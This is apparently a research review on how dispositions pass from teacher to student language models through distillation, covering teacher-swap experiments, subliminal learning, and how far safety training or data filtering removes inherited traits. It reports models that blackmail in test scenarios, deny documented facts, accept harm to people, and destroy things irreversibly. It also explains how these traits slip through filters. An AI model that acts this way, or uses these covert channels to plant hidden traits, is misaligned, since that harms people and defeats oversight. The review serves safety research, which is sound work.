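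The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed blackmail and date confusion, but the student trained on answers from Olmo's original teachers did not. Both students had the same starting model and the same prompts, so the difference came from the teachers' answers. The scores of the students of Kimi and GLM also rose and fell with their teachers' scores. Google DeepMind published the rates only in charts, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

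However, the students' rates differed from their teachers'. The teachers showed more date confusion but blackmailed less often. Google DeepMind suggests that only some of a teacher's traits transfer on these prompts. For instance, a student might pick up the habit that leads to blackmail without the restraint that usually stops the teacher.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's but hardly depended on which teacher answered them. The starting model also mattered, since Olmo trained on Olmo's data scored significantly lower than Gemini trained on the same data. This is a little surprising because Soligo and colleagues found no such difference, though they studied Gemma rather than Gemini and compared the models before any SFT. Google DeepMind doesn't know whether Gemini's SFT prompts leave the model's behavior in this situation unspecified or include some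 that elicit frustrated answers.

The three traits behaved differently, so they are unlikely to share one cause. If the student had simply learned to be Gemini, it should have acquired all three.

The blackmail results need one more check, because a model can't blackmail anyone without noticing the opportunity:

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{notices}).$$

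The finished Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its low blackmail rate probably reflects its ability and is weak evidence about its disposition. The comparison between Gemini students is sounder. The student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the others, but it also blackmailed least often when it did notice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one student notices 80% of the time and blackmails in half of those cases, for a rate of 40%. Another notices 70% of the time and blackmails in a tenth of those cases, for a rate of 7%. If the students had differed only in noticing, the second would have blackmailed 35% of the time, so most of the difference comes from what the students do once they have noticed. Google DeepMind's results follow roughly this pattern.

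### Mixing the answers of two teachers

To find the answers responsible, the team first mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. If every answer contributed equally, a student with a share $f$ of Gemini answers would score

$$y(f) = (1-f)\,y_{\text{Olmo}} + f\,y_{\text{Gemini}}.$$

Date confusion stayed close to this line. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to emerge with fewer Gemini answers. Google DeepMind takes the gradual rise as mild evidence that the student infers a persona from the data as a whole. But the rise would also be gradual if many answers were mildly affected and each added a little.

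The team then chose prompts by topic. For role-play, it took the 540 prompts that either Gemini or Olmo's original teacher had answered by playing a role. For dates, it took the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. The effect on the matching trait (blackmail for role-play, date confusion for dates) was the same in both cases.

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
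|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present, with almost no change |

Changing the teacher on 5% to 7% of the prompts added or removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind describes the chosen sets as both sufficient and necessary. The first row supports "sufficient", but "necessary" is too strong, because the trait survives in the last row without any of Gemini's answers to those prompts. The third row shows that Olmo's answers to them are enough to suppress the trait.

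Google DeepMind thinks that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, and that a student that learns to play roles also learns to blackmail. The other groups of prompts included 210 that either model refused, 89 of them from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, and 2,327 where either answer mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these groups affected date confusion more than expected, but almost all of them affected blackmail, especially when the team added a few Gemini answers to mostly Olmo data. Learning to play roles is therefore probably one of several ways a student learns to blackmail.

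Using Gemini's answers on just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, under 1% of the data, increased blackmail. The blackmail test is noisy, and some of Gemini's answers may have been compliant, because the group includes prompts that only one of the two models refused. Still, a developer that takes only its safety examples from an outside teacher can't assume that it is getting only refusals.

Deleting training examples also worked poorly in a study that didn't vary the teacher. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 of its SFT examples. They ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each of seven behaviors, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviors, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Deleting the top 10% didn't reduce one of the behaviors, assuring users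 that their feelings are valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained such language.

The ranking methods themselves seem to work. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, the student gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated test questions. Deleting the 6,000 examples that an LLM judge ranked highest reduced this to zero, while random deletion reduced it to 13.9%. Filtering therefore worked when the behavior came from one distinct source. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the behaviors in Olmo's real data were already present before SFT, which only brought them out.

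Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the top-ranked examples reduced it. Training on coding problems alone did not produce it, but adding the top-ranked examples to the coding problems did. A student may therefore learn to refuse from a fairly small set of refusals but pick up traits like blackmail from many kinds of answer. If so, filtering could remove inherited refusals but leave the teacher's other dispositions. Google DeepMind didn't test refusal as an outcome in its teacher swap, so this remains a guess for Gemini.

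### An open replication

Outsiders can't repeat the Gemini experiment, because Google has not released the pretrained model. In July 2026, Arthur Conmy ran similar experiments on models with public weights and released 77 sets of trained weights as *Hereditary Weights*. Each experiment used about 20,000 prompts sampled from the same Olmo SFT data, with a teacher and a student from different model families. He trained the students with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights and freezes the original ones. For one of the traits, generating the answers cost about $3 and training the student about $30.

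The blackmail teacher was Gemma 4 31B. It blackmailed almost every time in a version of the scenario where its assigned goal of serving American interests conflicts with the company's plans. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had already gone through chat training.

| Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.7% (7 of 150) |
| Trained on Gemma 4's answers | 25.8% (116 of 450) |
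| Same, with the role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Same, with the role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The 844 role-play prompts made up 4.2% of the total. Changing the teacher on these prompts cut the increase from 21.1 points to 4.0, or by about four-fifths. If every answer had contributed equally to the increase, the swap would have lowered the rate by only about 0.9 points. The unfiltered rate ranged from 21% to 31% across three training seeds, so deletion could have had a small effect that went unnoticed, but not one as large as the swap's.

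The untouched Nemotron is a weak baseline because, as *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) also notes, fine-tuning alone can erode safety. A Nemotron student trained entirely on another teacher's answers would be a better control. The swap partly makes up for the lack of one, because the student given Gemma's answers to 96% of the prompts had just as much training and still blackmailed far less often. Fine-tuning by itself therefore probably accounts for little of the rise in blackmail.

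The tendency to blackmail did not transfer to every student. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on Gemma 4's answers, blackmailed in 0% to 1% of trials, with 90 trials per condition. Conmy considered whether it lacked the skill to handle the scenario's tools and reasoning, but the Qwen and Nemotron students both engaged with the task and both used tools inconsistently, so the reason for its low rate is unclear. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student blackmailed in one case in 30, but that result is less informative because nearly half of its responses degenerated into gibberish.

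In the negative emotion experiment, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was again Qwen3.5-9B-Base. An autorater removed every training example with any sign of negative emotion, about 1,000 of the 20,000. The student still averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale, mostly from mild expressions. This was well below its teacher's score but clearly above that of a control student taught by Llama 3.1 70B. Conmy then combined the flags from several autorater passes, which nearly doubled the number of deleted examples. The average fell only to 0.63, a change within the variation between seeds.

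Conmy tested two other explanations for the difference. The first was response length, since longer responses offer more chances to express distress, but the students of Gemma still scored higher than the control per character. The second was that the student had come to identify as Gemma and adopted a reputation it had picked up in pretraining. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but left it just as negative. This counts against the third explanation in Google DeepMind's list, at least for this trait.

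Conmy's result seems to contradict Google DeepMind's finding that the teacher made little difference to negative emotion, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Conmy deliberately paired a teacher that is one of the most distressed models known with a student from a family with very little distress. Google DeepMind's student was a Gemini model, which may already have picked up some of the trait in pretraining, leaving less for a teacher to add. Both results could be right, in which case negative emotion can come from a teacher, but Gemini's mostly comes from elsewhere.

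The third trait was the false denial of documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of such facts in a set of 90 questions. The student was the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, chosen because the pretrained Qwen already had much of the trait. A classifier found only four examples on sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000 used for training. After Conmy deleted those, the student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for Llama without this training. The denials must have come from answers on other topics, and follow-up work suggests that general political content may be responsible.

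The difference between an assistant and a model that only continues text could explain some of the gap between 35% and 1%, but a further experiment makes it unlikely to be the main reason. Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the 20,000 Qwen-answered ones. When Qwen answered the new prompts too, the student denied 48% of the facts. When the more honest Gemma 3 27B answered them, the student denied about 5%.

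Unlike in the role-play swap, Conmy removed none of Qwen's answers here, but Gemma's 660 honest answers were enough to override them. A successful replacement therefore doesn't prove that the replaced answers caused a trait, since the new answers may teach the student to behave differently. Evidence that certain answers cause a trait has to come from adding them to clean data, as Google DeepMind did when it added Gemini's role-play answers to Olmo's. For a developer who only wants to remove the trait, having a better teacher answer the prompts closest to the problem works whether or not the original answers caused it.

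### Why subliminal learning is an unlikely cause

Subliminal learning was an obvious possible explanation, because in Anthropic's account it persists despite rigorous filtering of references to the trait. But it works best when teacher and student began as the same model. The teacher's trait then amounts to a change from starting weights that the student shares, and training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction, whatever the text is about. Models with different starting weights lack this correspondence.

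Blackmail and date confusion transferred between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the two models have different starting weights, as Google DeepMind points out. They may still share pretraining data, so the similar results with Kimi and GLM are useful. Conmy's experiments all paired models from different families.

Newer work weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed on a liking for particular animals through number sequences. When teacher and student were built from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of pretraining data differed, 19% did, and the median among them was 0.8 points. Between two different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5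 points. So the effect can cross between unrelated models, but it is usually tiny. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a letter-counting ability passed between copies of one model through unrelated answers, but not between model families. A Nemotron student from another family reached 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for its control.

Larger effects do cross model families when the training data is ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted attitudes through filtered answers to everyday instructions, and this worked whichever model wrote the answers and whichever model trained on them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers found subtle traces of the attitude in the filtered data, which people and LLM judges can often identify. The attitude would then have spread through mild examples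 that the filter missed. The traits from Gemini and Gemma may well have spread the same way, though nobody has found the particular traces.

Feng and colleagues also found that LoRA amplifies hidden transfer, so Conmy's students might have inherited less if all of their weights had been trainable. In one test, a student trained with the smallest LoRA named the teacher's favorite animal in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. The teacher and student in that test started from the same model, but the planted attitudes also spread more strongly under LoRA.

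### How much the swap can attribute

Changing the teacher while keeping the prompts fixed isolates the effect of the teacher's text within SFT better than any comparison of training stages can, but the text still reflects many things besides the teacher's disposition. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on identical prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a test of learning from documents, depending on the teacher, and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student. The students also picked up their teachers' typical length of reasoning. A student that reasons for longer may notice more opportunities for blackmail, so the blackmail rate among students that noticed an opportunity is more informative than the overall rate.

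A teacher's wording can affect the student separately from the content of its answers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared answers in a teacher's wording with the student's own rewrites of the same content. The teacher's wording gave the student a stronger trait and reduced its general ability more. The Gemini experiment would benefit from an extra arm that uses rewritten Gemini answers, which would keep their content but remove much of their style.

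Three traits are also a small sample, chosen because Gemini has them and Olmo doesn't. Date confusion may not be specific to Google's models. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test in which two Gemma models didn't doubt the date much more than a Qwen model did. Conmy tested Gemma and Gemini models for the trait, using 64 documents per model, and found no cases, even in newer Gemini Flash models, so that test may have been too weak to detect it. Blackmail is the trait closest to real harm, but it is also the noisiest and the most dependent on ability. Neither study measured how often the students refuse harmful requests.

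The biggest gap is that none of the Gemini students received safety training of their own after SFT on 10,000 examples. The experiment therefore measures the teacher effect before a student's own safety training, but not the residual teacher effect after it. Gemini's later training stages seem to change its safety behavior little, which suggests that inherited traits could survive them, but those stages followed SFT on Google's full data. Measuring the residual effect would require giving the student of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student of Olmo's teachers the same safety training, then repeating the three tests.

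## Students of contrasting teachers given the same safety training

Tang and Yen gave students of contrasting teachers the same safety training and then tested them again, a step missing from the Gemini experiment. Their models were much smaller than Gemini. In one student model, a 14.6-point difference in harm avoidance shrank only to 12.8 points.

### Teachers that differ in one disposition

Tang and Yen made the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of Qwen3-32B using scenarios that briefly described workplace decisions. Each scenario had one ending that accepts a risk to people and one that avoids it, and the two versions learned to favor opposite endings. The original model served as a "base" teacher.

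A fourth version, the control, learned trivial preferences, such as recording distances in meters rather than feet, to test whether the training format alone changes a model's disposition. Its harm avoidance was 48.6%, not significantly different from the original's 50.6%. Tang and Yen had piloted a different format, in which models agreed or disagreed with statements about personality, but abandoned it because the control reproduced 68% of the shift toward accepting harm.

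The altered teachers kept the original's capability as well as its refusals. All four versions scored between 74.0% and 74.5% on MMLU-Pro. But the harm-avoiding teacher was a little more cautious than the original even when only property was at risk. It put the operational goal first in 87.0% of those scenarios, compared with 92.3% for the original and 97.8% for the harm-accepting teacher.

For the distillation data, Tang and Yen started with 16,364 science and reasoning questions and kept the 6,943 that every version had answered correctly at least once. Each student trained on one teacher's correct answers to these questions, so no teacher's students saw more wrong answers than another's. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

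The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, all of which could follow instructions before distillation. In one test scenario, an AI that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies already used them, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe routes.

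The table gives harm avoidance for each student, including students of a second set of teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

| Student | Teachers made from | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Base teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | Qwen3-32B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
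| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Small | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral-Small | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Mistral-Small | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% |

With the Qwen3 teachers, every student follows the expected order. Comparing each student only before and after distillation would still have been misleading. Granite became 4 points more harm-avoiding after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, but almost 21 points more harm-avoiding after learning from the base teacher's answers to the same questions. The harm-accepting teacher therefore left Granite 16.6 points less harm-avoiding than the base teacher did.

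The Mistral teachers influenced their students less than the Qwen3 teachers did, although the harm avoidance gap within each pair of teachers was similar (26.8 points for Mistral and 31.4 for Qwen3). The gap between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting Mistral teachers was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason. Sharing a developer with the teacher doesn't seem to be enough for strong inheritance, since Ministral inherited less from the Mistral teachers than Qwen2.5 did.

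Tang and Yen repeated the Qwen3 experiment with two more random seeds for two of the students. Across the three runs, the gap was 27.7, 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. The direction of the gap is therefore reliable, but the first run gave the largest gap for both students, and the safety training used the students from that run.

### The difference that remains after safety training

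Tang and Yen took the Qwen2.5 and Granite students of the base and harm-accepting Qwen3 teachers and trained separate copies in three ways:

- Generic DPO used 5,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with the safer response preferred.
- Targeted DPO used 5,000 generated pairs in the style of ManagerBench. Half favored protecting people over the operational goal, and half favored the goal over property.
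- Safety SFT used 5,000 PKU-SafeRLHF responses to the same prompts as generic DPO.

The gaps in the table are percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Student | Further training | Harm avoidance, base teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Gap | HarmBench compliance, base / harm-accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 | 21.0% / 20.5% |
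| Qwen2.5-7B | Generic DPO | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 | 7.0% / 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted DPO | 54.0% | 38.9% | 15.0 | 21.5% / 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety SFT | 3.1% | 3.5% | −0.4 | 60.0% / 60.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% | 16.6 | 9.0% / 7.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Generic DPO | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Targeted DPO | 62.6% | 55.0% | 7.6 | 9.5% / 6.0% |
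| Granite-4.1-8B | Safety SFT | 7.6% | 4.1% | 3.5 | 64.5% / 61.0% |

The residual teacher effect, the gap that remains after generic DPO, is 88% of the original gap for Qwen2.5 and 42% for Granite. Measured in log-odds, the shares are 83% and 45%, so a ceiling on the scores explains little of Granite's decline. Targeted DPO, which trained the students on almost exactly the choice that the test measures, left Qwen2.5's gap as wide as before.

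How much the teacher matters relative to the safety training depends on the student. Generic DPO raised harm avoidance by 37.5 points in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher, putting it well above the base teacher's student without DPO. In the corresponding Qwen2.5 student, DPO added only 8.3 points, and the student still scored below the base teacher's student without DPO. Replacing a quarter of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the base teacher's before distillation had the same effect on Qwen2.5 as all 5,000 DPO pairs, and it added 7.2 points for Granite.

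After generic DPO, Granite's students differed in their willingness to accept harm to people, but a refusal test would have missed this. Both complied with 0.5% of HarmBench requests, and on SORRY-Bench the student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with fewer requests than the other, 8.2% against 10.2%. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern, with 23.0% against 30.7%, so a developer who chose by these scores would have picked the student more willing to accept harm in both cases.

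Safety SFT made all four students much less safe. Their harm avoidance fell below 8%, they complied with at least 60% of HarmBench requests, and they lost 13 to 27 points on held-out MMLU-Pro questions. Garbled answers can't explain the low harm avoidance, because the students gave clear answers in the property scenarios and chose the operational goal at least 99% of the time. Tang and Yen did not establish why SFT had these effects. Its peak learning rate was 20 times the one they used for DPO, so the results don't show that SFT is generally the worse method. SFT closed the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students by pushing both close to zero harm avoidance, so it did not repair the inherited disposition.

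Tang and Yen ran each kind of safety training only once per student, so their significance tests cover variation between test scenarios but not between training runs. When they repeated the distillation step, harm avoidance sometimes differed by 4 to 9 points between runs of the same student. Qwen2.5's residual of 12.8 points is above that range, but Granite's 7.0 points is within it, so the Granite result needs repeating before anyone relies on its size.

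Tang and Yen also did not give the same DPO to an undistilled student, so the residual is the difference between students of two teachers, not between a distilled student and an undistilled one. They left the harm-avoiding teacher out of this stage, so it is still unknown whether unusual caution survives safety training as well as unusual tolerance of harm does.

Developers can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment. The students have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their safety training used 5,000 pairs, far fewer than the roughly 200,000 in Olmo 3's DPO stage. More training might close the gap. Tang and Yen also altered the teachers deliberately. Two teachers that a company would actually consider might differ less in disposition, or differ in many other ways at once. Finally, the students' developers had already instruction-tuned them before distillation, and Tang and Yen's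 safety training came afterward. A student that starts from pretraining alone would learn how to be an assistant from the teacher's answers, and could inherit more.

The effect of the safety training also depended on the harmful tool's name. In PropensityBench, an AI agent's approved tool keeps failing while a harmful alternative remains available. When the alternative had an openly harmful name, Granite's harm-accepting student called it in 74.7% of runs before generic DPO and 26.4% after. When the same tool had a harmless-sounding name, the rate fell only from 86.4% to 70.4%, even though the tool's description still stated the consequences. The larger drop may be exaggerated, because more than half of the DPO-trained student's runs ended early and the benchmark counts unfinished runs as safe.

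### Where the signal is in the teacher's output

Correct answers to science questions don't discuss whether to risk hurting pedestrians, so something less obvious must carry the disposition. Tang and Yen looked for it by giving both altered teachers the same partial answers and comparing the token each was most likely to write next. The teachers disagreed at about 2% of positions. Tang and Yen then retrained the students with those positions excluded from the loss, and trained others with the same number of randomly chosen positions excluded.

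| Student | Gap with all tokens | Gap without random tokens | Gap without the tokens where teachers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

Leaving out these tokens reduced Granite's gap to well below 16.7 points, the smallest gap in any of its ordinary runs. The evidence from Qwen2.5 is weaker because one of its ordinary runs had a gap of 18.7 points with every token included. Neither student lost a significant amount of accuracy on held-out questions.

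The most common tokens on which the teachers disagree are mostly articles, punctuation and formatting marks. None of the 40 most frequent for either teacher relates to harm, so a filter that searches for suspicious words would have nothing to remove. The teachers disagreed on the word "how" in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

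Other experiments also find a concentrated signal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens per response account for about 70% of the difference a trait makes to the probability of the text. But Tang and colleagues, who studied how animal preferences pass through number sequences, found that a signal can be spread out. They replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random draws that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. The transfer that survived was 40% to 92% in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

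Paraphrasing doesn't remove the signal either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the teachers' answers, then trained students on the rewritten answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more harm-avoiding than the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

The choice of rewriter also affected the student's harm avoidance. The Qwen2.5 student ended up 14.5 points less harm-avoiding than before distillation when Ministral rewrote the base teacher's answers, and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding when Granite rewrote them. That 33-point difference is larger than the gap between students of the two altered teachers, so using rewritten answers to control for style in effect adds a second teacher.

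The disposition also passed to students that weren't trained on any text from the teacher. Tang and Yen ran on-policy distillation with three seeds for each of two students, and the harm-avoiding teacher produced the more harm-avoiding student in all six comparisons. The average gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite, much smaller than when the students trained on the teachers' text. But the learning rate was a tenth as high, so the experiment doesn't establish that on-policy distillation is safer. On-policy distillation also made Granite less accurate on the held-out questions in every run.

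A teacher's scores can convey information that never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues distilled animal preferences on-policy, they screened the students' text for mentions of the preferred animal, but the teacher's probabilities still favored words for that animal as possible next tokens. Removing the names of ten animals from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

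### Subliminal learning and the shared starting model

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known example of transfer through unrelated text. A teacher with some trait, such as a fondness for owls or broadly misaligned behavior, generated only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them acquired the trait. Traits also passed through computer code and mathematical reasoning. Transfer occurred only when teacher and student started from the same model or from models that behaved alike.

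A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta_T$ to them. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the model's output. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

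$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, but the inequality doesn't determine how far they move, and the trait may hardly change. The guarantee doesn't hold when the starting weights differ.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations in roughly one direction, and that a student trained on the numbers the model then generates learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait. The shift affects both what the model likes and which numbers it favors, but the effect on numbers is specific to each model, so a student from another family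 cannot learn the preference from them.

Tang and Yen's result fits the broad definition of subliminal learning, because the training text was unrelated to the trait. But their teachers and students had different starting weights, so the shared-weights argument can't explain it. The worked answers may instead contain mild traces of the teacher's disposition, like those that researchers found in the *Phantom Transfer* data.

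Agents can also pick up unsafe habits from text that contains no examples of them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to prefer deleting things, had it write plans for safe tasks, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. They then trained students, which started as the same Llama model, on the remaining plans. In a simulated workplace, these students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Students of a teacher trained in the same format to prefer reversible actions did so in 11.2%, which suggests that the format accounts for only a small part of the increase.

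The evidence that this habit crosses model families is weaker. In a simpler test, a Qwen student chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of cases on average, up from 16.2% before distillation. The rates in the three training runs were 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one ended far below the baseline. Dang and colleagues also tested the effect of format only in Llama students.

### How transfer grows as the teacher loses its refusals

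Tang and Yen kept their teachers' refusals intact, whereas König and colleagues weakened refusal in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by adjusting their internal activations to five different degrees. Each altered teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to those prompts.

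Their transfer ratio is the student's increase in compliance with harmful requests divided by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{control student}}}{A_{\text{altered teacher}} - A_{\text{unaltered teacher}}},$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate. A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited none of the teacher's lost refusals, and 1 means that it inherited all of the loss. The table omits the weakest setting, which barely changed the teachers.

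| Weakening of refusal | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 student lost its refusals only after its teacher had lost nearly all of its own. The Qwen2.5 student's loss began earlier and grew steadily. A developer who finds no transfer from a slightly flawed teacher therefore can't assume there will be none from a badly flawed one, and a ratio from one model family may not apply to another. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were degenerate, which makes the ratio at that setting less reliable.

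These ratios are rough, since König and colleagues used only 100 harmful prompts. For the Llama-2 student that complied with 25% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17.5% to 34.3%. The setup also favors transfer, because each student started from the same model as its teacher. None of the students had safety training afterwards, so the ratios measure the teacher's effect before such training, and nobody knows how much of that effect a round of DPO would remove.

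The same calculation works for Tang and Yen's students of the two altered Qwen3 teachers. Before any further training, the students' gap averaged 74% of the teachers' gap for Qwen2.5 and 62% for Granite over three runs. Both ratios exceed the highest one for refusal, even though these teachers and students had different starting weights. Disposition may transfer more easily than lost refusals do, but Tang and Yen also used about seven times as many training examples, which could also explain the higher ratios.

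The amount of data probably matters. Feng and colleagues found that more distinct examples strengthen hidden transfer, while repeating a small dataset doesn't have the same effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more examples than a very small LoRA. Tang and Yen trained their students with LoRA, as did König and colleagues, so their results may overstate what full fine-tuning on a small dataset would pass on. A company that fully fine-tunes on millions of examples could still see strong transfer.

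König and colleagues also wondered whether repeated distillation would amplify the problem. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested this in one Qwen model by passing a harmless trait through ten successive students. The trait weakened sharply in the first student, then faded slowly over the next nine.

### A teacher trained for safety from the start

Shang and colleagues asked whether a teacher can pass on unusually durable refusals. They compared SafeLM, which was trained for safety during pretraining, with a teacher that acquired its safety only in post-training. Unlike Tang and Yen's students, which were already assistants, theirs all started as the pretrained SmolLM2-1.7B.

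The table gives average compliance with harmful requests before and after one pass of training on math problems, along with average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Text written by | Compliance before math training | Compliance after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with no teacher | – | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student of the safety-post-trained teacher | Student | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
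| Student of SafeLM | Teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student of SafeLM | Student | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SafeLM itself, after safety post-training | – | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |

Shang and colleagues list all five models as having had safety post-training, but the distilled students did not get it as a later stage. Their training combined it with distillation in a single loss:

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{distillation}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{own}}.$$

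The second term is ordinary SFT on general instructions and two safety datasets, the same data that the student with no teacher trained on. All the students therefore had comparable safety training, but the experiment can't show whether a teacher's influence survives later safety training.

The student wrote the text in both cases, but the choice of teacher made a difference of 1.6 points before the math training and 10.7 points after it. Only SafeLM's student did better than the student with no teacher, so on-policy distillation alone does not explain its durable refusals. SafeLM may have had an advantage, however, because it was scoring answers to prompts from the collections used in its own pretraining.

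Results for a larger student, Llama-3.2-3B, help separate the teacher's contribution from that of the student's own safety training. After the math training, compliance rose by 18.2 points in the version with only its own safety training, 13.5 points in the version with only distillation, and 9.9 points in the version with both. Each source therefore added some protection that the other did not. A full two-by-two design would also include the untouched model.

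A refusal test before the math training would have wrongly predicted which of two of these versions would comply with fewer harmful requests afterwards. The Llama student with both kinds of training initially complied with 1.7% of harmful requests, compared with 0.6% for the version with no teacher. After the math training, it complied with 11.6%, while the version with no teacher complied with 18.7%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student also benefited from distillation, complying with 11.9% after the math training, compared with 16.7% without a teacher. Shang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

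SafeLM's students did not inherit all of its robustness. With no unsafe answers in the math data, the SmolLM2 student had a 17-point advantage over the student with no teacher. When Shang and colleagues mixed in unsafe answers, this advantage fell to 6 points at 10% of the data and disappeared at 20%, while SafeLM itself still complied with only 23% of harmful requests.

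## Distillation into students that already had safety training

A developer can also start with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and distill a new skill into it. If the student then refuses fewer of those requests, the teacher may have contributed little to the loss, even though it is an obvious explanation.

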